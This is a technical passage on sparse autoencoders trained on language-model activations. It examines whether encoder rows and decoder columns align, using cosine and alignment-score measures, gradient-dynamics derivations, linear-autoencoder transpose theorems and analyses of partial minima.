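# Do the encoder and decoder of an untied sparse autoencoder converge to the same directions?

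## The two weight matrices and how their agreement is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. It has two weight matrices: the encoder, which determines which parts are present in a given input and how strongly, and the decoder, which holds the direction each part contributes when the SAE reconstructs the activity. Each part therefore has two vectors, and in most current SAEs nothing in the architecture forces them to point the same way. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, observe that practitioners use the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to steer the model towards it, and that it is not obvious which one is the "true" direction. The choice hardly matters if training brings the two vectors together,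 but otherwise anyone who refers to "the direction" of a concept has to say which vector they mean.

### From an activation to its reconstruction

For each token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that many SAE studies use, this vector has 512 entries at the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A common hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few of these directions.

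A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but language models appear to represent many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that they do this by using more directions than dimensions, with some overlap between them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that this helps only when each concept is rarely active, because interference would cancel the benefit if many overlapping directions were active at once.

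An SAE tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Let x be an activation with d entries and m the number of hidden units, or latents, with m usually much larger than d. The SAE computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Write eᵢ for row i of W_enc and vᵢ for column i of W_dec. Latent i fires with strength zᵢ, which is eᵢ·x plus a bias if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and it adds zᵢvᵢ to the reconstruction. Some versions subtract the decoder bias from x before encoding. That amounts to a different encoder bias and leaves the directions alone.

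Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², but this alone would not make the code sparse. The older method adds a penalty λ‖z‖₁, a constant times the sum of the firing strengths, so that any activity increases the loss. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty and use TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. They point out that the L1 penalty also pushes the surviving strengths towards zero, a bias that TopK avoids. The JumpReLU in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) instead gives each latent a learned threshold and zeroes whatever falls below it.

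As a small example, suppose activations have two entries and the SAE has three latents, with decoder columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6). For now, the encoder rows equal the decoder columns, every encoder bias is −0.5, and there is no decoder bias. The activation x = (2, 0.3) has dot products 2, 0.3 and −1.78 with the three encoder rows. Adding the bias gives 1.5, −0.2 and −2.28, and ReLU leaves z = (1.5, 0, 0). The decoder returns 1.5 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. A TopK encoder with k = 1 and no bias would give z = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder would return (2, 0), with a squared error of 0.09.

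If the first encoder row changes to (1, 2) and everything else stays the same, the first latent fires at 2.1 instead of 1.5. The reconstruction becomes (2.1, 0), which is longer but still along (1, 0). The difference is larger for the activation (0, 1). The first latent did not fire on it before, but now fires at 1.5 and adds (1.5, 0) to the reconstruction, even though the activation has no component in that direction. The encoder row determines when and how strongly a latent fires, while the decoder column alone determines the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

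### Tied weights and the two ways of starting untied

The simplest way to make the two matrices agree is to tie them, which keeps W_enc equal to the transpose of W_dec throughout training, so each encoder row is the same vector as its decoder column. Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights in 2023 for three reasons. They expected the direction that detects a feature and the direction that defines it to be the same or highly similar, tying halves the memory the model needs, and it removes any ambiguity about which direction to interpret. Only the first reason is a claim about the data, and a tied SAE cannot test it because tying forces the directions to match. They reported no loss of performance on the residual stream but some loss on activations from MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons inside a transformer.

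In the same autumn, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) left the matrices untied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, having found that the encoder their SAEs learned was not the transpose of the decoder. They worked on MLP activations, where Cunningham and colleagues had seen tying do some harm, so the two groups disagree less than they seem to.

Untied weights have since become the usual choice, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the SAE with independent encoder and decoder weights the standard one. But *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still ties the weights of a TopK SAE to make training more stable and the features more coherent.

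The way an untied SAE is initialised bears directly on the question of convergence, and the practice has changed. Bricken and colleagues used the PyTorch default, which fills each matrix with its own random numbers, so an encoder row and its decoder column begin with no relation to each other. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) replaced this with transposed initialisation, in which the decoder columns start in random directions, the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, and each is then free to move. Gao and colleagues also used transposed initialisation, stressing that the matrices are matched only at the start. They wanted to prevent dead latents, because without countermeasures up to 90% of latents stopped firing altogether. The transposed start and an auxiliary loss together reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. The transposed start also lowered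 the reconstruction error. Anthropic's 2025 recipe keeps it in rescaled form, W_enc = (d/m)W_decᵀ, for SAEs that reconstruct their own input, but draws the matrices separately when the model has to predict a different set of activations from the one it receives.

The terminology can be misleading. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, use "tied initialization" to mean initializing one matrix as the transpose of the other, and list it among the defaults of SAEBench, a widely used benchmark for SAEs. The matrices are no longer tied after the first step of training. The term "independent weights", as used in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, means only that the matrices are separate parameters and doesn't specify how they were initialized.

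Testing whether the encoder and decoder converge from unrelated starting points requires initialising them independently. Their cosine then begins near zero, so if it ends high, training raised it. If one matrix is instead initialised as the transpose of the other, the cosine begins at exactly one, and a high final value may be left over from initialisation. Such a run can still test whether an aligned pair stays aligned, because a low final value means training moved the vectors apart.

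In both cases, dead latents can make the average cosine over all latents partly a measure of the initialisation. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a latent that never fires receives no gradient on its encoder weights. Its decoder column also receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, because that gradient is proportional to the firing strength. A latent that is dead from the start therefore keeps its initial cosine, whether close to one or close to zero, unless an auxiliary loss or a weight penalty changes it.

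Even the 2023 runs of Bricken and colleagues were not a clean test, because they revived dead latents at four points in training and restarted each one with parallel encoder and decoder vectors. They picked an input that the SAE reconstructed badly, set the latent's decoder column to a unit-length copy of that input, and set its encoder row to a shorter copy.

### Measuring agreement inside one SAE

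The most common measure is the encoder–decoder cosine,

cosᵢ = (eᵢ·vᵢ) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖vᵢ‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The sign matters, because a negative value means that the latent's encoder row leans away from the very direction the latent adds. Jedryszek and Crook use the cosine to filter out collapsed latents, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses it on published SAEs to check whether the two vectors carry the same information.

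Brzozowski and Chung prefer the plain dot product aᵢ = eᵢ·vᵢ, which they call the alignment score. It is the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix W_enc W_dec. Bricken and colleagues had already plotted this quantity in 2023, alongside each latent's bias and firing frequency, to separate a cluster of very rarely firing latents from the rest. If the activation is s times the latent's decoder column, for some positive s, and the biases are ignored, a latent with a positive score fires at s·aᵢ and adds s·aᵢ·vᵢ to the reconstruction. A latent with a score of 1 therefore reproduces this activation at full size, and one with a score of 0.5 reproduces it at half size.

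A third measure, the own-partner rate, is the share of latents whose encoder row has a higher cosine with its own decoder column than with any other column in the SAE. A latent can miss even when its cosine with its own column is high. For example, if two decoder columns are 20° apart and a latent's encoder row lies between them, 12° from its own column and 8° from the other, its cosine is 0.98 with its own column but 0.99 with the other, so it counts as a miss. A row with a cosine of only 0.3 with its own column counts as a hit if its cosine with every other column is lower. The rate therefore measures whether encoder rows can be matched to their own decoder columns by cosine, which is a weaker requirement than parallel vectors in some SAEs and a stricter one in others.

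A measure of agreement should not depend on changes to the weights that leave the SAE's output the same. Multiplying a latent's encoder row and bias by a positive number c and dividing its decoder column by c is one such change. The latent fires c times as strongly but contributes the same vector to the reconstruction. (In a TopK SAE, c must be the same for all latents, since otherwise it changes which ones rank among the k largest.) Anthropic's 2024 recipe uses this symmetry to convert a trained SAE into an equivalent one whose decoder columns all have length one. The symmetry also means that an L1 penalty needs a safeguard. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every zᵢ tiny and every decoder column huge. The usual safeguards are to fix the column lengths at one or to weight each firing strength by the length of its column.

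The rescaling changes neither the alignment score, because (c eᵢ)·(vᵢ/c) = eᵢ·vᵢ, nor the cosine, because it ignores the lengths of both vectors. Brzozowski and Chung nevertheless give this invariance as their reason for choosing the score over the cosine, which they say would not capture the symmetry. The two measures differ when only the encoder row is doubled, which does alter the SAE. The score then doubles, while the cosine stays the same.

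The score and the cosine can disagree badly. For the decoder column (1, 0) and the encoder row (1, 2) from the worked example, the score is 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1, which suggests perfect agreement, but the cosine is 1/√5, or about 0.45, an angle of 63°. Brzozowski and Chung's toy model shows how this happens. It has one latent, two dimensions, no biases, no sparsity penalty and a single training point x. Perfect reconstruction requires x = αv for some α, and the latent must fire at exactly α, so e·x = α(e·v) = α and the score has to be 1. If v is (1, 0), every encoder row of the form (1, t) meets this requirement, so the encoder row can be at any angle below 90° to v.

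The cosine and the score disagree in the other direction at the start of training under Anthropic's 2025 recipe. With 512 dimensions and 4,096 latents, the encoder starts as one eighth of the decoder's transpose, so every cosine is exactly 1. The random decoder columns have an average squared length of one third, so the typical score is about 0.04. A low score can therefore come from a short encoder row as well as from a misaligned one.

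Each measure also needs a baseline. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and its distribution is close to normal for large d. The mean absolute cosine is therefore about √(2/(πd)). This is 0.035 at d = 512, the figure Jedryszek and Crook quote when comparing decoder columns with one another, and 0.017 at d = 2,304, the dimension of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Even a cosine of 0.3 is thus very unlikely to arise by chance. Jedryszek and Crook call a latent "alive" if its cosine is above 0.1, a much more lenient threshold that about one random pair in a hundred would pass at d = 512.

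The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, but real activations often vary far more along some directions than others. If both matrices favour the same dominant directions, any encoder row will have an above-chance cosine with any decoder column, whether or not the two are partners. The own-partner rate helps here because it compares each encoder row's partner with the other decoder columns of the same SAE. For unrelated random matrices, the rate is 1/m on average, or 0.02% with 4,096 latents.

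### Agreement between two SAEs

Much of the literature on whether SAEs "agree" compares latents across separately trained SAEs, rather than the encoder and decoder of one SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, take two SAEs that differ in their random seed and ask whether a latent in one has a counterpart in the other. Latent 7 in one run need not correspond to latent 7 in the other, so they first pair the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. They do this separately for the encoder rows and the decoder columns. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as shared between two runs only if both matchings pick the same counterpart and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

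*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines "encoder-decoder agreement" as the fraction of latents for which the encoder matching and the decoder matching select the same latent in a second SAE. This metric doesn't measure the angle between an encoder row and its own decoder column, so two identical copies of one SAE would score 100% even if every encoder row were perpendicular to its decoder column. Conversely, two tied SAEs can learn different dictionaries even though each has an encoder-decoder cosine of exactly 1.

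The baselines differ too. A study that reports each latent's highest cosine with any latent of another SAE is taking the maximum of thousands of values. With 4,096 random columns in 512 dimensions, that maximum averages about 0.16, more than four times the chance level for a single fixed pair.

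## Theory: what training does to the encoder–decoder pair

Training can align a latent's encoder row and decoder column even when they are initialised separately at random, because each vector appears in the other's gradient. This can happen even though no term in the usual loss rewards alignment. How closely they align depends largely on how small the initial weights are and on whether the loss penalises large weights.

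### Early training from small, independent weights

A short derivation shows the pull in its simplest form. Take one latent of a ReLU SAE with no biases and no sparsity penalty, and let e be its encoder row and v its decoder column. Let r = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error and S the set of inputs on which the latent fires. The brackets ⟨·⟩_S stand for an average over all training inputs in which inputs outside S count as zero. Gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error changes the two vectors at the rates

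e′ = 2⟨(v·r) x⟩_S

v′ = 2⟨(e·x) r⟩_S

where time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At the start the weights are small, the reconstruction is close to zero, and the error r is therefore close to x itself. Putting x in place of r gives

e′ = 2Cv and v′ = 2Ce, with C = ⟨x xᵀ⟩_S.

The matrix C is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Adding and subtracting the two equations separates them:

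(e + v)′ = 2C(e + v)

(e − v)′ = −2C(e − v)

In every direction within the span of the inputs that activate the latent, the sum of the encoder and decoder vectors grows exponentially and their difference shrinks exponentially. If C is the identity matrix and the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, their cosine at time t is tanh(4t), which rises from 0 at the start to 0.76 at t = 0.25 and 0.96 at t = 0.5. At t = 0.5, each vector is slightly less than twice its initial length, so vectors that start small enough are still small when they are nearly aligned.

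The derivation assumes that S stays constant while e changes direction, that all the latents together reconstruct very little of the input, and that the optimiser is plain gradient descent. The second assumption is acceptable for PyTorch's default initialisation. With 512 dimensions and 4,096 latents, encoder rows start with a length of about 0.58 and decoder columns about 0.20, and the initial reconstruction is about a quarter as long as the input.

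C is never exactly the identity on real activations. It shrinks as the latent fires less often, so a latent that fires on 1% of inputs aligns about a hundred times more slowly than one that fires on similar inputs all the time. The sum e + v also grows fastest along the top eigenvector of C, the direction in which the firing inputs are largest overall, so both vectors turn towards that direction whether or not it corresponds to a feature.

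Biases and sparsity penalties break the symmetry between the encoder and decoder. An encoder bias b adds 2b⟨x⟩_S to v′ and nothing to e′, so it moves only the decoder column, along the average input that makes the latent fire. A plain L1 penalty of strength λ subtracts λ⟨x⟩_S from e′. This term does not shrink with the weights, so if they start very small, it can stop the latent from firing before the two vectors align.

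Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that this early phase occurs more generally in networks whose output quadruples when all weights double, which is true of a ReLU SAE without a decoder bias. If the initial weights are small enough, they stay small long enough for each hidden unit's weights to either settle approximately into a fixed direction or shrink towards zero. In their illustration, with 20 hidden units and initial weights of about 10⁻⁵, the loss barely changed while the units' directions converged.

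Their theorem covers networks that output a single number, so applying it to an autoencoder is an extrapolation. In the corresponding calculation for one latent, the directions v and e that it can settle into satisfy Cv = μe and Ce = μv for some number μ. If μ is positive, then C²e = μ²e, and because C has no negative eigenvalues, Ce = μe and v = e. The latent can also shrink to zero. In the derivation above, this happens when v starts as exactly −e, because the sum of v and e is then zero and only their difference, which shrinks, remains.

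Very wide networks can lower their loss without their encoder and decoder directions aligning. *Benefits of Jointly Training Autoencoders* (2019) proves that the loss of an untied ReLU autoencoder falls exponentially when both layers train, starting from decoder weights with random signs. Its proof uses a kernel analysis that depends on the weights staying near their initial values. *Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens* (2021) describes the weights of untied, overcomplete autoencoders as hardly evolving in this regime. If the weights hardly move, a cosine between encoder and decoder directions that starts near zero stays near zero, so a low loss is not evidence of alignment.

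Other convergence proofs do not settle the question because in each of them the encoder determines the decoder. *Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders, and Achieving Them with Gradient Methods* (2022) proves that an untied autoencoder with Gaussian initialization reaches the global optimum in high dimensions, but its algorithm computes the best decoder for the current encoder at every step, so the decoder has no initialization of its own. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that their SAE training algorithm recovers the true features of a statistical model, but their SAE has tied weights.

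### What stops the pull

The early equations fail once the SAE reconstructs a good part of its input, because the error no longer resembles x. The exact equations are

e′ = 2Mᵀv and v′ = 2Me, with M = ⟨r xᵀ⟩_S.

At the start of training, M equals C. M later shrinks and may not stay symmetric. If the error reaches zero, M is also zero and both vectors stop changing, whatever the angle between them.

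The two vectors also differ in what they retain from initialisation. Every update to e is a weighted sum of inputs, so plain gradient descent never changes the part of e that is perpendicular to all of them. But the decoder's update contains the term −2⟨(e·x)²⟩_S v, which shrinks v in every direction. The rest of the update restores only the directions that help the reconstruction.

In Brzozowski and Chung's one-latent toy model, gradient descent without a penalty keeps ‖e‖² − ‖v‖² constant throughout training. This determines the final angle between the encoder e and the decoder v, which perfect reconstruction of the single training point x would otherwise leave open. Suppose e and v start equally long and the latent learns to reconstruct x perfectly. If the part of e perpendicular to x starts with length 0.1, the final cosine is 0.995. If it starts with length 1, the final cosine is only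 0.62. Typical lengths from PyTorch's default initialization, for the SAE size above, give about 0.86.

In the toy model, gradient descent from small initial weights tends to reach solutions in which the encoder and decoder are nearly parallel, while large initial weights preserve more of the initial mismatch. Brzozowski and Chung write that standard training leaves the agreement between encoder and decoder "entirely unconstrained". This fairly describes the angle in the toy model if one considers only the loss.

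Refinetti and Goldt (2022) find the same asymmetry in a much more complex model. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* derives equations for untied autoencoders with a few hidden units and high-dimensional inputs that vary strongly along a few directions and weakly along the rest. Without weight decay, the decoder's initial component in the weak directions decays exponentially, while the encoder's stays the same. The encoder learns each direction at a speed proportional to the variance there, so it can keep its starting noise even in directions where the data varies slightly. The derivation uses heuristic methods from statistical physics, but simulations match it closely. The autoencoders it covers have fewer hidden units than inputs, whereas SAEs have more.

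Refinetti and Goldt find that autoencoders with sigmoid-shaped units train in two phases, which they call "align, then rescale". The weights first turn towards the principal components of the data, the directions of greatest variance. The encoder weights then shrink and the decoder weights grow, which keeps the units in the nearly linear part of their activation function. Tying the weights prevents this rescaling, and the tied version hardly does better than chance. A unit's encoder and decoder vectors can therefore need different lengths even where they should share a direction. ReLU units are already linear when they fire, and in the same study they needed trained biases rather than this rescaling.

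The decoder also learns rare features slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) holds the latent activations fixed and calculates how quickly each decoder direction approaches its best value. If feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent α across K features, the slowest direction takes at least K^α times as long as the fastest under plain gradient descent. With 1,000 features and α = 1, it takes at least 1,000 times as long. Under natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for the local geometry of the model, all directions converge at the same speed. A rarely firing latent in an ordinary run may therefore have a low encoder–decoder cosine similarity because its training is unfinished.

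Kumar and Haupt show that small units near certain saddle points, where other units have already grown, also settle into a direction while they are still small, and that the remaining error determines this direction. For an SAE latent that starts growing late, M is then the average product of that error with the input, and e and v grow towards M's top right and left singular vectors, the pair of unit vectors for which v·Me is largest. If M is not symmetric, these generally differ. The encoder and decoder are therefore pulled towards agreement most reliably in latents that align before the others have explained much of the data.

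### Linear autoencoders and the weight penalty

Without the ReLU, we can work out where training ends as well as how it begins. A linear autoencoder reconstructs x as W_dec W_enc x, usually with fewer hidden units than input dimensions. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, characterise all the critical points of its loss, where the gradient is zero.

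Without a weight penalty, the encoder at every critical point is the pseudoinverse of the decoder, the matrix that undoes the decoder as far as possible. Its rows need not point in the same directions as the decoder's columns. For example, suppose two latents in two dimensions have decoder columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The encoder is then the decoder's inverse, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the reconstruction is perfect. Both alignment scores are 1, yet each encoder row is 45° from its own decoder column. The loss doesn't change if the encoder mixes the latents in any invertible way and the decoder undoes the mixing, so a parallel pair would have no lower loss than this one.

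Adding an L2 penalty λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²), which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, changes the result. Kunin and colleagues proved in their Transpose Theorem that, for any positive λ, the encoder is exactly the transpose of the decoder at every critical point.

The proof rests on the matrix M from the previous equations. In a linear autoencoder every latent is always active, so all latents share one M = ⟨r xᵀ⟩, averaged over all inputs. At a critical point each latent satisfies

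Me = λv and Mᵀv = λe.

Since x = r + x̂, M is the sum of ⟨r rᵀ⟩ and ⟨r x̂ᵀ⟩. The first term is symmetric and positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues). Multiplying Me = λv by vᵀ and summing over all latents shows that the second term equals λW_dec W_decᵀ, which is also symmetric and positive semidefinite, so M is too. Subtracting one critical-point equation from the other then gives (M + λI)(e − v) = 0. All eigenvalues of M + λI are at least λ, so it is invertible and e = v.

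With one input dimension, one latent, encoder weight w₁ and decoder weight w₂, the penalized loss is x²(1 − w₁w₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²). If λ is zero, every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum, including (0.1, 10). With x² = 4 and λ = 1, the only minima are w₁ = w₂ = ±0.87, where the product is 0.75 instead of 1. Once λ reaches 4, the only minimum is w₁ = w₂ = 0, and the latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction. In higher dimensions, where there is an angle to measure, the penalty likewise makes the encoder and decoder agree but shrinks the reconstruction.

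Kunin and colleagues also trained linear autoencoders from random starts with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, on synthetic data with 20 dimensions and 10 latents. The encoder and transposed decoder converged to each other only when the loss penalised the size of each matrix separately. They did not converge when the loss penalised the size of their product or had no penalty, so the early pull was evidently not enough to produce exact transposes in those runs.

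Plain gradient descent can make the encoder and decoder of a linear autoencoder transposes of each other without a penalty, if the starting weights are suitable. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) studies unpenalised linear autoencoders from "balanced" starts, which for two layers means W_enc W_encᵀ = W_decᵀ W_dec. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves this equality, and the product W_dec W_enc converges to the symmetric projection onto the top principal components. Together, these two facts make the matrices transposes of each other. Very small independent starting weights are nearly balanced, because both sides of the equality are close to zero, so they can have much of the same effect as a penalty.

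*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) extends the Transpose Theorem to penalties that differ from latent to latent. The encoder and decoder still match at every stationary point, and at the best solutions each latent corresponds to a single principal component. Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but rotates very slowly to the individual components within it, and this rotation slows further as the number of latents grows. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can therefore match well before either reaches its final direction.

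In *Conservativeness of untied auto-encoders*, Im, Belghanzi and Memisevic (2015) offer a different explanation for agreement without tying. They report that the encoder and decoder weights of nonlinear autoencoders commonly end up similar. Their argument concerns autoencoders trained to resist small changes in the input. For an input near the data, the vector from the input to its reconstruction approximates the gradient of the log-probability of the data. The derivative of a gradient is a symmetric matrix, so the derivative of the reconstruction with respect to the input should be symmetric too.

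They trained ordinary autoencoders with 500 hidden units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and measured symmetry on a scale where 100% is perfectly symmetric and a large random matrix scores about 50%. ReLU autoencoders reached 95.9%, or 98.7% when the weight vectors had a fixed length. These scores are consistent with aligned encoder–decoder pairs but do not establish them, because symmetry is a property of all latents taken together. In the two-latent example above, the derivative is the identity matrix, which is perfectly symmetric, yet each encoder row is 45° from its decoder partner.

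### What carries over to ReLU

With ReLU and an L2 penalty on both matrices, but no biases or sparsity penalty, each latent at a stationary point still satisfies Me = λv and Mᵀv = λe. So v and e have equal length and are left and right singular vectors of M with singular value λ. If M is symmetric and positive semidefinite, the subtraction from the linear proof still applies, and e equals v.

The proof that M has these properties no longer works, because each latent now has its own M, averaged over the set S of inputs that activate it. Splitting x into r + x̂ still gives two parts, ⟨r rᵀ⟩_S and ⟨r x̂ᵀ⟩_S. The first is still symmetric and positive semidefinite. The second has a known form only when averaged over all inputs, so it may not be symmetric when averaged over S.

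If a latent always fires alone, it behaves on its firing set as a linear autoencoder with one hidden unit, so the Transpose Theorem applies and its encoder and decoder vectors coincide. Latents that fire alongside it introduce the asymmetry, because the error they leave can correlate with their own contributions on S even if those correlations cancel elsewhere. The equations set no useful limit on the resulting angle. For instance, if M were λ times a rotation by 37°, every encoder–decoder pair 37° apart in the direction of that rotation would satisfy them, with a cosine of 0.8.

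A small penalty also acts slowly. In directions where M is close to zero and the error no longer drives learning, the difference e − v shrinks only at the rate 2λ. With λ = 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 10⁻³, plain gradient descent takes five million steps to reduce it by a factor of 2.7. A theorem about stationary points may be of little use for an SAE whose training stops long before that.

Many SAEs also keep each decoder column at unit length. Jedryszek and Crook point out that the L2 penalty on the decoder is then constant, so the penalty affects only the encoder. The stationary condition barely changes. The decoder column v and the normalised encoder row are still a pair of singular vectors of M, now with singular value λ‖e‖. If M is symmetric and positive semidefinite, the encoder row and v are again parallel, though no longer equal in length.

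The constraint has more effect on early training. If the encoder starts very small and the decoder columns have length one, the encoder changes most at first, moving towards Cv rather than v. For example, if C has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and v lies halfway between the two eigenvectors, the encoder row first approaches a direction with a cosine of 0.86 to v. As the encoder grows, v also turns, and if the early phase lasts long enough, both still converge to the top eigenvector of C.

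Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, alters the path further. Its first steps are about equally large for every weight. During these steps, when C is the identity, each entry of e increases if the matching entry of v is positive and decreases if it is negative, and the entries of v follow those of e in the same way. Matching entries with opposite signs move toward zero until one crosses it, and then both move away from zero at the same speed. The remaining difference between e and v then stays the same size, so the cosine keeps rising only because the vectors become longer.

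Adam can also change the unused part of the encoder, which plain gradient descent leaves unchanged. If all inputs are multiples of (2, 1), so is every encoder gradient, but Adam's first step is along (1, 1) or its opposite. Adam can therefore change the component perpendicular to the data, and it has no tendency to reduce that component. Brzozowski and Chung note that keeping columns at a fixed length by rescaling them after each step needs careful synchronisation with Adam, because the rescaling changes the weights outside Adam's own update. Neither Adam nor the rescaling changes where the gradient of the loss is zero, but both can change which of those points a run approaches.

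### Where training can get stuck

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse the whole loss landscape for SAEs and related models that have separate encoder and decoder weights and no biases. They assume that each activation is a sparse sum of true feature directions, and they approximate the loss by treating the features as if they appeared one at a time. The approximation becomes accurate when features are very rare.

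The central result is that the approximate loss is piecewise biconvex. Within a region where the same features activate the same latents, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the decoder when the encoder is held constant, and convex in the encoder when the decoder is held constant. It need not be convex in both together, and its shape changes from one region to another. Training can therefore reach a partial minimum, a point where changing only one of the two matrices cannot reduce the loss.

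Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. One latent is dead, and the other has encoder row (1, 1) and decoder column (½, ½). The live latent fires on both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), for a total loss of 1. Its encoder–decoder cosine and its alignment score are both exactly 1, although it represents neither feature.

The trap in this example is flat. The live latent could rotate towards (1, 0) with its encoder and decoder parallel, and both its alignment score and the loss would stay at 1. It would then represent one feature perfectly and the other not at all. Reducing the loss below 1 requires the dead latent, which receives no gradient.

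The general theorem implies that such points are common. If an encoder can divide the features among the latents so that at least one latent responds to several features, there is a partial minimum with that division and a positive loss. Tang and colleagues also show that a concept with several sub-concepts allows divisions in which one sub-concept has its own latent and the parent's latent does not activate on it, which is called absorption. The theorem does not establish how often gradient descent stops at these points, and changing both matrices at once may still lower the loss.

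Evidence that real runs get stuck comes from SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Resampling the dead latents after 5,000 steps lowered the final loss. This fits the theory, but more live latents would be expected to lower the loss anyway.

Zero loss also does not determine the directions, because many solutions satisfy the conditions for zero approximate loss when there are more latents than features. Tang and colleagues show a trained example with four true features in which no encoder direction matches any of the four, and the decoder directions are rotated to compensate.

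If each feature activates exactly one latent and features appear one at a time, each latent is a linear autoencoder with one hidden unit on its own group of features. At a partial minimum, or any other stationary point, where the latent contributes to the reconstruction, the part of its encoder row in the span of that group is exactly parallel to its decoder column, even without a weight penalty. Outside that span, the encoder row only has to keep the latent inactive on the other features. When features overlap, this can require a component pointing away from those features, which the decoder column lacks.

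## Theory: when the best encoder differs from the decoder

Even if every decoder column is exactly a true feature direction, the best encoder row for a latent may point in a different direction. The row has to respond to its own feature and not to the others, but when feature directions aren't orthogonal, a row parallel to the decoder column also responds to other features. The best angle between the row and the column depends on the angles between the features and on which features occur together.

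### Two features at an angle

Suppose two features have unit directions v₁ and v₂ at an angle θ, and the decoder columns equal these directions. An activation is x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂, where the sizes a₁ and a₂ are zero or positive. The reconstruction is exact if latent 1 fires at a₁ and latent 2 at a₂.

If both features can be active in any amounts, then for latent 1, e₁·x + b₁ must equal a₁ for every positive a₁ and every a₂. This requires the bias b₁ to be zero, e₁·v₁ = 1 and e₁·v₂ = 0. The encoder row must therefore be perpendicular to the other feature, so its cosine with its own decoder column is sin θ, which is 0.87 at 60° and 0.5 at 30°. The encoder row's length is 1/sin θ, and the alignment score is 1 at every angle.

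For example, two directions 60° apart can be v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the exact row is then e₁ = (1, −0.58). When both features have size 1, x is (1.5, 0.87) and latent 1 fires at 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If its encoder row were v₁ instead, latent 1 would fire at 1.5, because the second feature would add v₁ · v₂ = 0.5.

Now suppose that the two features never occur together and always have size 1. Let the encoder row be s·v₁ and the bias 1 − s, so that latent 1 outputs 1 on its own feature. On the other feature the sum is s cos θ + 1 − s, which ReLU sets to zero if s is at least 1/(1 − cos θ). At 60° the smallest such s is 2. The row is then (2, 0) and the bias −1, with a cosine of 1 and an alignment score of 2. At 30° the smallest score is 7.5. An exact encoder can now be parallel to the decoder, even though the feature directions are the same as before, because the features no longer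 co-occur.

The encoder row does not have to be parallel to its decoder direction. The row perpendicular to the other feature is still exact, and when the two features are 60° apart, its length is 1.15, compared with 2 for the parallel row. No exact row is shorter if some inputs contain neither feature, because those inputs rule out a positive bias. With the decoder fixed at the true directions, a light penalty on the encoder weights would therefore favour an encoder-decoder cosine of 0.87 over 1. The Transpose Theorem gives the opposite result for linear autoencoders, but there the decoder can move away from the feature directions.

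The best encoder also depends on the activation function. If the features never co-occur but vary in size, a ReLU latent cannot use a negative bias without distorting the sizes. The highest cosine an exact row can have with its decoder column is then sin θ again, unless the features are at least 90° apart. With TopK and k = 1, rows equal to the decoder columns are exact, because a feature of size a gives its own latent a and the other latent only a cos θ, so TopK always keeps the right one. With JumpReLU, whether parallel rows are exact depends on the range of feature sizes. At 60°, they are exact if the largest size is less than twice the smallest.

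### Many features and the covariance of the activations

With more features than dimensions, exact linear readout is generally impossible, but there is still a best approximation. Suppose the feature sizes are uncorrelated with one another, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. Ordinary least squares gives the row e that best predicts the size a of a feature with direction v, once the means are subtracted:

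e = var(a) Σ⁻¹v

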